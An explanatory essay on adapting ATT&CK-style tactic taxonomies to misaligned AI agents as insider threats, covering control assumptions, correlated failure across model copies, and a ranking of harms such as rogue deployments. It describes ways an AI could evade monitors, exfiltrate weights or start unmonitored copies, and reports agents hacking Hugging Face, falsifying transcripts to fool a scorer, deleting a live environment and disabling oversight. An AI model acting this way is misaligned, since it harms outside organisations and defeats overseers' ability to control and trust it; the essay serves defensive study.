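# ATT&amp;CK-style tactic taxonomies for misaligned AI as an insider threat

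## What insider threats, ATT&CK and internal AI agents are

A tactic taxonomy is a list of intruders' actions inside a computer network, grouped by purpose. Security teams use such lists to describe break-ins in common terms and to look for gaps in their defences. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, which the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, has published since 2015. MITRE designed it with human attackers from outside in mind. AI safety researchers now adapt it to AI agents working inside the company that built them. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks such as running code with little supervision. Researchers worry that the agent may be misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour depart from what the company intended. Its position is more like a disloyal employee's than a hacker's, because it already has permissions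 and work to do on the company's systems.

### Insider threat

The standard official definition in the United States comes from *Defining Insider Threats*, by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation. Insiders include employees, contractors, vendors, repair staff and anyone else with a badge or a network account, as well as people who have left.

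CISA's definition of an insider threat covers both unintentional and deliberate harm. A careless employee might ignore security updates, and another might mistype an email address and accidentally send a sensitive document to a competitor. Malicious insiders steal or sabotage for gain or out of a grievance. CISA also includes collusion, in which an insider works with someone outside the organization.

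Most network defences exist to keep strangers out. A firewall refuses connections from unknown machines, and a software patch closes a hole that an intruder could have used. Neither affects a person who logs in with a valid password for their job. The defender has to tell harmful use of an account from normal use, and the two can look the same in the records. If an accountant opens the payroll file one day to pay the staff and the next to memorise the salaries for a rival firm, the two log entries are nearly identical. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the design paper for the taxonomy, makes this point about valid accounts in general. People log in all day, so a security team should keep the data, but a login alone would rarely justify an alert.

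Organisations that worry about human insiders therefore watch the person as well as the account. *Insider Threat*, a training text from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), cites a report in which 80% of known American spies had shown behaviour of security concern and 25% had gone through a life crisis. These figures cover only spies who were identified, so visible warning signs may be less common among those who were not.

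CISA's definition covers "any person", which on its face excludes software. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum about AI models in US government agencies, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) call this a gap. They reduce the official definitions to two elements, authorised access and harmful action, whether intended or not, and argue that AI models now meet both. They call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. The claim about access is well supported, since the US military already runs AI models on classified networks. The evidence about conduct comes mostly from staged tests, which Pistillo and colleagues concede do not establish how a model will behave in actual use.

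Official guidance is moving in the same direction. CISA added material on AI when it revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the software company SailPoint, goes further than the guide explicitly does by counting "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise" as insiders, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

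### MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) began as a tool for exercises. In 2010 MITRE set up a research project called FMX, which used a live section of the company's own network to test ways of detecting what intruders did after they had broken in. One team imitated real attackers while another tried to catch them from data the machines recorded. Both teams needed the same catalogue of attacker behaviour, the first to write its scenarios and the second to measure its progress. Strom and colleagues date the first version, which covered only Windows networks, to September 2013. MITRE released it to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, and later extended it to macOS and Linux, mobile devices, cloud services and industrial control systems.

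ATT&CK is a model of outside attackers, but it fits insiders better than one might expect because it is based on the assumption of a breach, and much of it covers what happens after someone gets in.

ATT&CK's entries come largely from public reports on advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded groups that pursue a target for months or years. MITRE also includes techniques that professional testers have published, because real attackers tend to copy them. The catalogue is therefore limited to attacks that people have carried out or are likely to carry out. Relying on public reports also biases it. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and they describe ATT&CK's subject as "external adversaries". A company that catches an employee stealing has little reason to publish the details, and the record for AI agents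 goes back only a few years.

The structure rests on three terms:

- A **tactic** is the attacker's aim at a given moment, the "why" of an action. Getting hold of passwords is one.
- A **technique** is a way of achieving that aim, such as copying stored passwords out of the operating system. Many techniques divide further into sub-techniques, for instance by the place where the system stores the passwords.
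- A **procedure** is what a particular attacker did, tools included. Strom and colleagues give the example of the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to extract passwords from the memory of a system process.

Procedures change all the time. Tactics change slowly, since attackers want much the same things from one year to the next.

MITRE presents ATT&CK as a matrix, a table in which each column is a tactic and the cells below it are techniques for achieving it. The Persistence column, for example, lists recorded ways of staying in a network, such as scheduling a task that reruns the intruder's program at set times. Each technique has its own page, which lists the groups known to have used it and suggested ways to detect or prevent it.

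A technique can appear in several columns because one action may serve more than one aim. Similar actions can also belong in different columns. Deleting files to deprive the owner of them falls under Impact, while deleting files to remove evidence falls under a separate tactic for hiding. Classifying an action therefore requires judging its purpose, which may not be clear from the log.

The enterprise matrix, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics. The meanings below paraphrase the one-line descriptions on MITRE's site.

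| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
| --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning later operations |
| Resource Development | Set up resources to support the operation |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide actions, or make them look normal |
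| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see, or cannot trust, what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the environment is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather data that serves the goal |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems in order to control them |
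| Exfiltration | Steal data |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19, as the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, so the code refers to the broader tactic in any analysis from before April. Version 20, released on 13 October, still has 15 tactics, but the number of techniques rose from 222 to 227 and sub-techniques from 475 to 479, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

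MITRE has changed ATT&CK's tactics before. It separated Collection from Exfiltration because attackers gather data and remove it at different times, and defenders can catch the two activities in different places. It added Impact in 2019, when ransomware and disk-wiping attacks no longer fitted a scheme built around theft. Strom and colleagues expect that applying the method to a new domain may require new or different tactics, which could include some specific to AI.

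### A matrix has no fixed order, and a kill chain does

An older model, the kill chain, covers some of the same ground. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, developed it at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, drawing on intrusions that the company's incident response team had observed between 2004 and 2010. They took the term from US military targeting doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven phases:

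1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects a target.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder builds a harmful file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting back door.
6. Command and control: the back door opens a channel to a machine outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder goes after what they came for.

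Each phase in the model depends on the ones before it, so a defender who blocks any single phase stops the attack. A defender who detects an intruder at installation can also infer that the four earlier phases succeeded. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one attacker over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the attacker gets past the December defences with new packaging and a new delivery route, but reuses the exploit, and a later safeguard stops the attempt. By June the defenders have safeguards from weaponisation to command and control.

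MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK's tactics as "unordered", and a single intrusion need not include all of them. Although the columns run roughly from planning to damage, an attacker may well collect some data, go back to steal another password and then collect more.

Most of the kill chain does not apply to an insider. Its first six phases describe how an outsider gets into a network and gains control there, but an employee already has access. That leaves defenders only the seventh phase to block, and the model describes it in little detail. Hutchins and colleagues note that other researchers have built phase models specifically for malicious insiders. With a matrix, defenders can leave the irrelevant columns empty and use the others.

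### AI agents inside AI companies

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expected companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, because AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour. A company that automates some of their work can pull further ahead of its rivals.

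Internal AI agents mostly do ordinary engineering. They write the software that trains and runs AI models, help design chips, and produce and sort training data. According to Stix and colleagues, Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies.

Agents need access to the company's systems to do these jobs. An agent that fixes a bug in a training program has to read the company's code, change it and run the result on the company's machines. An agent that prepares training data has to open the data stores, and what it writes there shapes what a later model learns. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that coding agents at OpenAI can use tools, code repositories and workflows that resemble those of human staff.

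The closest outside look came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The law firm Akerman highlights the findings on permissions in a summary for executives. The strongest agents independently completed engineering work that would take human experts hours to weeks, with permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or make human review mandatory. One company gave its agents separate login credentials with tailored limits. Separate credentials matter because when an agent works through an employee's account, an investigator may struggle to tell from the login records which of them acted. The assessment ended in mid-March, and the companies may have tightened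 their rules since.

An agent with this much access can do damage without any hostile goal. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. Under CISA's scheme, the same act by a human engineer would probably count as an unintentional insider threat.

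### A human insider, coded by tactic

Coding a case means breaking it into actions and assigning each one a tactic. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a manufacturing firm has accepted a job with a competitor and wants to take along the designs for an unreleased product. CISA describes this kind of theft, done in the hope of advancing a career, as an intentional threat.

| What the engineer does | Tactic | Evidence left behind |
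| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches the shared drives to find out where the designs are | Discovery | Search records, much like any colleague's |
| Finds a colleague's password in some old notes | Credential Access | A record that the engineer opened the notes |
| Uses the password to open the project folder and copies the designs to a laptop | Collection | The colleague's account active on the engineer's laptop, with an unusual number of files read |
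| Renames the copies to look like holiday photographs | Stealth | File names that do not match the contents |
| Uploads them to a personal storage account | Exfiltration | Outbound traffic to a service that other staff also use |

Ten of the fifteen columns are empty. Initial Access is empty because the firm gave the engineer access when it hired them. A stricter analyst could list the engineer's morning login there, since ATT&CK treats the use of valid accounts as a technique, but the same entry would apply to every employee. The third row could also be tagged Privilege Escalation, because the password opens a folder that the engineer had no permission to see.

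Most of these actions have innocent explanations on their own. People search shared drives, read old notes and upload photographs. Using the borrowed account is the only clear breach of the rules, and a defender would most likely start there. Blocking it would end the theft if the actions formed a kill chain, but here the engineer could instead ask the colleague for the files, and the colleague, who has no reason to be suspicious, might well send them.

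## Stating the assumptions about the AI insider

The engineer who stole the product designs was easy to analyse, partly because we could assume a single thief with one job, one set of permissions, an ordinary motive and a memory that lasted from one week to the next. None of these assumptions carries over to an AI agent. An analyst has to decide each point before filling in a matrix, because the agent's presumed aim and what else it can reach can change which tactic an action belongs under, or make the action matter far more.

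### Six assumptions

The decisions concern the agent's goal, access, knowledge and skill, as well as the number of instances and their ability to coordinate. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company may run thousands at once.

Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) list the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's planning in *GDM AI Control Roadmap*. They assume that one or more highly capable models inside the company are "untrusted", meaning that the company lacks strong assurance of their alignment and treats them as adversaries. Every instance of such a model is also untrusted. They assume that all these instances share one adversarial goal, which stays the same whatever the task, though each instance may have different information and tools. The instances are also assumed to do their best to coordinate, evade oversight and achieve the goal. Human employees, and AI models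 below a certain level of capability, count as trusted.

The AI's assumed goal determines how far apart in time and place two connected actions can be. If the goal is the same in every context, a small change to one project may be preparation for harm in another, and the analyst has to look for links between them. An agent whose goal comes from the task itself, such as passing a test, has little to gain once the task is over, so slow preparations like influencing the training of a later model are less of a concern.

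The access an AI insider already has affects how much some tactics matter. A human who wants to steal a file has to find it and get permission to open it. Phuong and colleagues point out that among thousands of AI instances, some may already be able to open the file, and the difficulty is passing it to an instance that can get it out of the company. An analyst who pools the permissions of all instances will therefore rate Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement lower than for a human. Both tactics matter as much for a single agent with narrow permissions as they do for a human.

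Assumptions about the AI's knowledge mostly affect the Discovery tactic. A model that the company has trained on its own code and documents already has some idea of where things are, so it needs to search less and leaves fewer traces. Decoys, such as a fake password file that no honest user would open, may also need redesigning.

The AI's assumed skill determines which techniques are worth listing. In *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to limit harm from untrusted AI, explains that its researchers assume the AI is excellent at planning attacks but measure how well it carries them out. In an early experiment, they built a system that wrote code with hidden flaws, some of which got past every safeguard. They used the proportion that got through as a cautious estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that safety was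 zero. Without some limit on the AI's skill, defenders would have nothing to plan, and Phuong and colleagues expect safeguards of this kind to become infeasible against a vastly superintelligent system.

The number of AI instances can change. An agent that runs unauthorized jobs on the company's computers may be adding copies of itself to the attack, while an employee who does the same is misusing equipment. Phuong and colleagues therefore treat internal misuse of computing power as much more serious when an AI does it than when a person does.

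Coordination is harder for agents than their numbers suggest, because each instance runs for a limited time and may lose its memory at the end. A human insider can remember a plan for years without writing it down, but a group of agents has to store its plan somewhere and pass it on, which gives defenders something to find. If the analyst assumes that agents can coordinate, defenders have to examine many agents' records together, since an attack may be split into steps that look harmless individually. Otherwise, they can judge each agent's record separately.

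Analysts should also state the assumption that all human employees can be trusted, because it excludes some cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with British official guidance on human insiders. The safety case, which concerns a company called RobotCorp, leaves out an AI that influences or trains up a disloyal employee and an AI that opens the company's systems to an outsider. CISA's definition of insider threat includes collusion, so an analyst who borrows Google DeepMind's list should check whether to add it.

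### Worst case and expected case

Phuong and colleagues plan for a situation in which attempts to align the model have already failed. They consider it safer there to overestimate the adversary than to underestimate it, so their list implies that untrusted models are more hostile and better coordinated than they actually expect.

Redwood Research also argues that safeguards that work against the worst case will work if the AI turns out to be less capable or less hostile, and that the assumptions make testing simpler. One team looks for the most damaging strategy it can find, another defends, and nobody has to prove that the AI would have been too disorganised to try it. Cryptography offers a precedent, since designers there assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key.

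The same post acknowledges that worst-case assumptions have drawbacks. Most of the risk may lie in situations where some of the assumptions are false, particularly since the first dangerous models may not be very coherent. Worst-case testing also undervalues low-effort measures that depend on the AI's weaknesses. For example, having one copy of a model check another's work could be very effective if the copies do not collude, but a test that assumes perfect collusion will show little benefit from it. The post's author would devote about half of the research in this field to worst-case assumptions, and had become less enthusiastic about them over the previous year.

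An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how the assumptions compare with real behaviour. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. The worst case in the table combines the assumptions of Phuong and colleagues with those of Redwood Research.

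| Assumption | Worst case | What investigators found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | One adversarial goal in every context | Mainly to get a passing score from the benchmark's automated scorer, often on impossible tasks |
| Access | The combined access of all instances | Separate test environments at first, then shared credentials and tools |
| Knowledge | Exact knowledge of the safeguards | A mistaken belief about what the scorer checked |
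| Skill | Excellent strategy | Joint results probably beyond any single agent, along with overconfident errors |
| Number | Every instance of the untrusted model | About 1,200 agents on a shared message board, out of tens of thousands launched; about 700 in the attack |
| Coordination | Best effort by all instances | Assignments and agreed rules, with some conflicts and broken agreements |

An analyst who assumed isolated agents would have missed the main danger, while assuming a lasting plan against OpenAI would have meant misreading the motive, though the resulting safeguards might still have helped. It therefore makes sense to use worst-case assumptions when testing whether a safeguard holds, and expected-case assumptions when deciding which problem to work on first. Redwood Research recommends something close to this for dangerously capable models, which is to put most of the effort into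 the worst case and then give extra weight to low-effort measures that seem less valuable under worst-case assumptions.

### Where the human analogy holds and where it fails

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders, and they support the claim by comparing models with well-known spies, leakers and saboteurs. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to online news outlets. In tests, AI models have likewise reported information without telling the organisation that ran them. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, denied the city administrative control of parts of its own network, and models have tampered with systems they were working on. Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defence contractor, kept classified material at home and in a car. The nearest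 behaviour in models is an attempt to copy their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another place. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state and avoided detection for decades. Models have similarly lied about their actions and tried to disable the mechanisms that oversee them.

The people did these things in real jobs, though, while the models did them mostly in experiments. Pistillo and colleagues' second argument depends less on the experiments. Government agencies already vet and monitor their staff but may not do the same for AI models, so a model could pose a greater danger even if it behaved no worse. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under adversarial conditions in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls to limit the harm from any that pass the tests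 but misbehave later.

The analogy is strongest on access and trust. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), co-written by a former head of the British government's protective security agency, describes a human insider as someone who abuses an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm, and finds that the same description fits an AI system. The paper also compares when the two become threats. Most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining, and few arrived with a plan. An AI model may likewise acquire a harmful tendency before deployment, or later, when new data or edited instructions change its behaviour. Both can also accumulate permissions. Employees often keep their old access when they change roles, and an agent might persuade a manager that it needs more access to finish its work.

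Since neither kind of insider can work without access, defenders have to judge actions in context, as Phuong and colleagues emphasise.

The deterrents that apply to human insiders do not carry over to AI insiders. An employee who considers selling secrets risks their career and prison, and some companies have relied on this more than on technical barriers. Phuong and colleagues name the theft of data and intellectual property as an area where AI agents will require new defences. Martin and Mercer still see a use for deterrence against outsiders, who might not plant or manipulate an AI insider if they expected to be caught.

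Speed is another difference. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 50 agents joined the board and exchanged over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message. A security team that reviewed the logs once a day could have missed the whole beginning. Phuong and colleagues conclude that companies will need automated review and response, because people may be too slow and expensive for the volume of work.

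In return, defenders can read the reasoning that an agent writes as it works, examine activity inside the model, reset its memory and replay an incident under different conditions. They can also block its actions or make it wait for approval without hurting morale. No employer can do all this to a person. However, an agent's written reasoning and transcripts can be incomplete or false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

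### Ten thousand employees and ten thousand copies

The largest difference from human insiders is that copies of a model are likely to go wrong together. Phuong and colleagues put insider threats at under 0.1% of human employees, and warn that the share among a company's AI agents could be close to 100%. A worked example that assigns a probability of 0.001 to both a human employee and an AI model shows why the average is misleading. The AI figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the true value.

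Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, each malicious with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The expected number of malicious employees is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2, so the actual number will almost always be between 3 and 20.

Now suppose the company runs 10,000 instances of one model, which has a 0.001 probability of being misaligned. If the model is misaligned, all its instances are. The expected number of misaligned instances is again 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, but the actual number is either 0 or 10,000.

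| | 10,000 independent employees | 10,000 instances of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of bad actors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none | About 1 in 22,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all are bad | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that an author and a reviewer are both bad | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row matters for two-person approval, which many companies require for sensitive changes on the theory that two colleagues are unlikely to be disloyal at once. If one instance of a model writes the change and another instance of the same model approves it, the second check adds no protection in this example, because the chance that both are bad is the same as the chance that one is.

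The company with human staff should expect a few malicious employees at any time, and it learns little about the others by catching one. If one AI instance is confirmed to be misaligned, all 10,000 are suspect, and the company may have to withdraw the model. However, Phuong and colleagues note that a company could spend a great deal on auditing a single model and learn something about every agent that runs on it, whereas spending that much on auditing a single employee would make no sense.

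"None or all" is a simplification, because identical copies can behave differently in different situations. Only a small fraction of the agents that OpenAI launched took part in the message board, but of the 533 active on it during the main period of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Exposure to the board apparently accounted for much of the difference. The example can allow for such differences. If only 5% of instances meet the situation that triggers the bad behaviour, either none or 500 will misbehave.

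Using a different model as the reviewer may not restore independence either. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model, but the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

### Control incidents and near-misses

A company that wants to count such events needs a rule for what to include. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published one in October 2026, in voluntary guidance containing ten recommended practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The guidance uses the US government's now-preferred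 term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI).

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines two kinds of event:

- An **SI control incident** occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose is to set the limits of the task or to keep humans in oversight.
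- An **SI control near-miss** is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and hidden triggers for bad behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model. If an agent forwards a user's private messages because concealed text in an email told it to, the attacker is the primary cause. If the agent forwards them against the rules because that is a quick way to finish its task, the event could be a control incident. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* also separates attacks on agents from accidental harm by misaligned ones.

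The exclusion makes a control incident narrower than an insider threat. Martin and Mercer consider the most dangerous human insiders to be those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. The AI equivalent would be an agent under an attacker's control, which does not meet the agencies' definition. A company's insider programme still has to deal with such agents, but in those cases the assumed goal is the attacker's.

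A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident without hacking anything.

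The definition is harder to apply to groups of agents because it mentions only operators and adversarial sources. During the Hugging Face incident, agents gave each other assignments, and Wijk and colleagues note that the recipients may have taken these as instructions. OpenAI had not asked any of the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the natural reading is that the event as a whole was uninstructed, even if some agents were acting on another agent's assignment.

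### The dispute over intent

The agencies' definition avoids the word "malicious", and there is a serious argument for this. Malice is a kind of intent, and critics doubt that anyone has shown intent in an AI model. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, make this criticism of research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and such anecdotes persuaded many researchers. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

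Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the work on AI: too many striking anecdotes, too few control conditions and too much language that assumes a human-like mind. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. That result shows that the models can do this (a capability), but it is weaker evidence that they tend to do it without being pushed (a propensity). Summerfield and colleagues still take the risk seriously, which is why they ask for better experiments.

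Martin and Mercer raise similar doubts from a personnel security perspective. They discuss a test in which a model traded shares on an insider tip and hid the real reason from its manager. Most people would infer from the manager's disapproval that they should not make the trade. Martin and Mercer argue that a language model may fail to draw that inference without intending to deceive anyone as a human would.

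The usual reply is that defenders can plan for an AI's actions without knowing its motives. A deleted database is lost whether the agent deleted it out of hostility, misunderstanding or excessive zeal. The safety case for RobotCorp takes this approach, assuming that the AI is misaligned and assessing whether monitoring and other controls would catch the resulting behaviour. Human insider programmes do much the same when they cover careless employees as well as disloyal ones.

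That reply doesn't establish how likely the actions are. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that if an agent has no motivation to scheme, the risks that depend on scheming may never occur. A company could then spend heavily on the wrong threat. An agent's purpose also affects how its actions are coded, since an agent that deletes a log by mistake has destroyed evidence without using the Stealth tactic. Analysts can record the action and its effect as facts and mark the purpose as an assumption.

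In July 2026, Phuong and colleagues knew of no natural example of an AI coherently pursuing the harmful goals they plan against. The findings on Hugging Face, published that August, do not clearly supply one. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, so carelessness is a poor description of their behaviour. Yet they mostly sought information about how the benchmark would score them. When they considered falsifying their records, the reasoning Wijk and colleagues saw was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people.

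## Listing the harms to prevent, from sabotage to rogue deployment

After settling the assumptions about the AI, the analyst decides which outcomes the company most needs to prevent. This comes before sorting actions into tactics, because a tactic matters for what it leads to. Suppose an agent looks up which machines hold the company's newest model, which falls under ATT&CK's Discovery tactic. The lookup is routine if the agent needs the model for an approved experiment. But if the agent then starts a copy that nobody monitors, the same lookup was a step towards the company losing control of the model.

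An analyst who started from ATT&CK's columns would also adopt its assumptions about how intrusions end. The last two columns, Exfiltration and Impact, suit most human intruders. But an AI agent might do its worst harm by writing a misleading safety study, without stealing or breaking anything, and such sabotage is hard to classify as a tactic.

### Catastrophes with and without a rogue deployment

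Buck Shlegeris's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Redwood Research, 2024) sorts AI catastrophes by whether a rogue deployment comes before them. A catastrophe here is an outcome that the company does not want even once, such as an AI seizing power or starting a war. A rogue deployment is a running copy of the model without the safety measures, such as monitoring, that the company applies everywhere else. In most cases this means AI agents running without human knowledge or permission.

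A catastrophe without a rogue deployment happens with every safety measure in place, because none of them catches it in time. When there is a rogue deployment, something first goes wrong under the safety measures that lets it start, and the rogue deployment then does the damage. Shlegeris calls the start of a rogue deployment an instrumental catastrophe, because the company has lost control of the situation, and the final outcome a terminal catastrophe.

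A company therefore has to show that, while its safety measures are in place, the AI will not directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will start. People often leave the first task to safety staff and the second to security staff. Shlegeris thinks this is a mistake, because a scheming AI that writes the company's software would quite likely choose a rogue deployment as its best strategy.

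Rogue deployments take two forms:

- In an **external** rogue deployment, the model's weights leave the company and run on hardware it does not control. Whoever runs them can also retrain the model to remove its safety training.
- In an **internal** rogue deployment, the model runs inside the company's own datacentre. An agent that does AI development on a machine holding its own weights may already have everything it needs to start an unmonitored copy.

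People can cause either form. An employee might run the model for personal gain or skip the safety steps out of laziness, and senior leaders might use it in a power struggle. Hackers who cannot steal the weights could run the model on the company's own servers and use it remotely. Shlegeris suspects that defences against disloyal staff and outside hackers would provide most of what is needed to stop a scheming AI of roughly human ability. If he is right, a company loses little by borrowing a taxonomy of human attackers.

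Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments mainly because starting one is much easier than causing a catastrophe. Building weapons or amassing power takes a lot of work and, unless the AI is wildly more capable than people, many separate actions, each of which gives the company a chance to notice. An agent that can already reach the weights may need only a short program to start a rogue internal deployment.

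Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring catches each harmful action with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. A plan of 10 actions goes unnoticed with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. A plan of 1,000 actions goes unnoticed with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if an AI can start a rogue deployment in 10 monitored actions and carry out the other 990 where nobody is watching, the 1,000-action plan also has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed.

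The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but most of the catastrophes Shlegeris can imagine without a rogue deployment violate that assumption. An AI might find an input that makes the monitor approve everything. It might plan in a code that neither people nor the monitor can read. Or it might spread the harm so thinly that no single answer looks wrong, for instance by slipping deliberate errors into intelligence analyses until a government starts a foolish war. Shlegeris also allows that some catastrophes might take only a few actions. The most compelling case is an AI that sabotages the alignment of its successors by corrupting their training data.

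Rogue deployments can range in size from part of a small training job's compute allocation to most of a datacentre. Shlegeris considers even the small ones dangerous, because ten GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for an hour could let an AI take thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a more lasting foothold.

### A ranking of threats

Ryan Greenblatt ranked the threats in Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (2025). Greenblatt treats rogue deployments as the extreme case of a broader group, violations of "security invariants", which are rules that must always hold, such as the rule that monitoring covers every internal agent. This group also includes agents gaining permissions they should not have, large undeclared training runs, and theft of the company's research secrets. The other two groups are sabotage of work that bears on AI risk, and harmful side effects,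 such as an agent talking staff out of their safety concerns.

An AI could break a security rule in a few actions, while sabotage and side effects mostly require it to behave badly many times. A reader commented on the post that harm caused by a few actions may not happen quickly. For example, an agent could corrupt a batch of training data in one step, and the company would still have until the next training run to catch it.

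Greenblatt's priorities, from most to least urgent, are to prevent:

1. Rogue internal deployments, in which instances run in the company's datacentre completely unmonitored.
2. Sabotaged or useless work, above all on safety research that people can easily check, then on other software, then on partly checkable tasks such as biodefence.
3. Other security failures, including self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to outside servers.
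4. Substantial manipulation of people.
5. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on tests of what the AI can do.
6. Sabotaged or useless work that people cannot easily check, such as strategic advice.
7. Very large side effects without a rogue deployment, such as terrorism or hacking other organisations.

The order assumes a company that takes misalignment seriously enough to pause development for about six months. For a less willing company, Greenblatt would put useful, unsabotaged work first, because preventing rogue internal deployments might be infeasible. If a pause of more than five years were likely, preventing self-exfiltration might move up to second, since an escaped AI could make the pause unworkable.

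Greenblatt's assessment of the last item now looks too optimistic. Greenblatt thought that preventing such side effects was "plausibly very easy" so long as the company monitored its agents reasonably well. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was one such side effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Greenblatt could fairly reply that reasonable monitoring was missing in both cases. Even so, a company drawing up its list today has good reason to place this harm higher.

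### Rogue internal deployment compared with stolen weights

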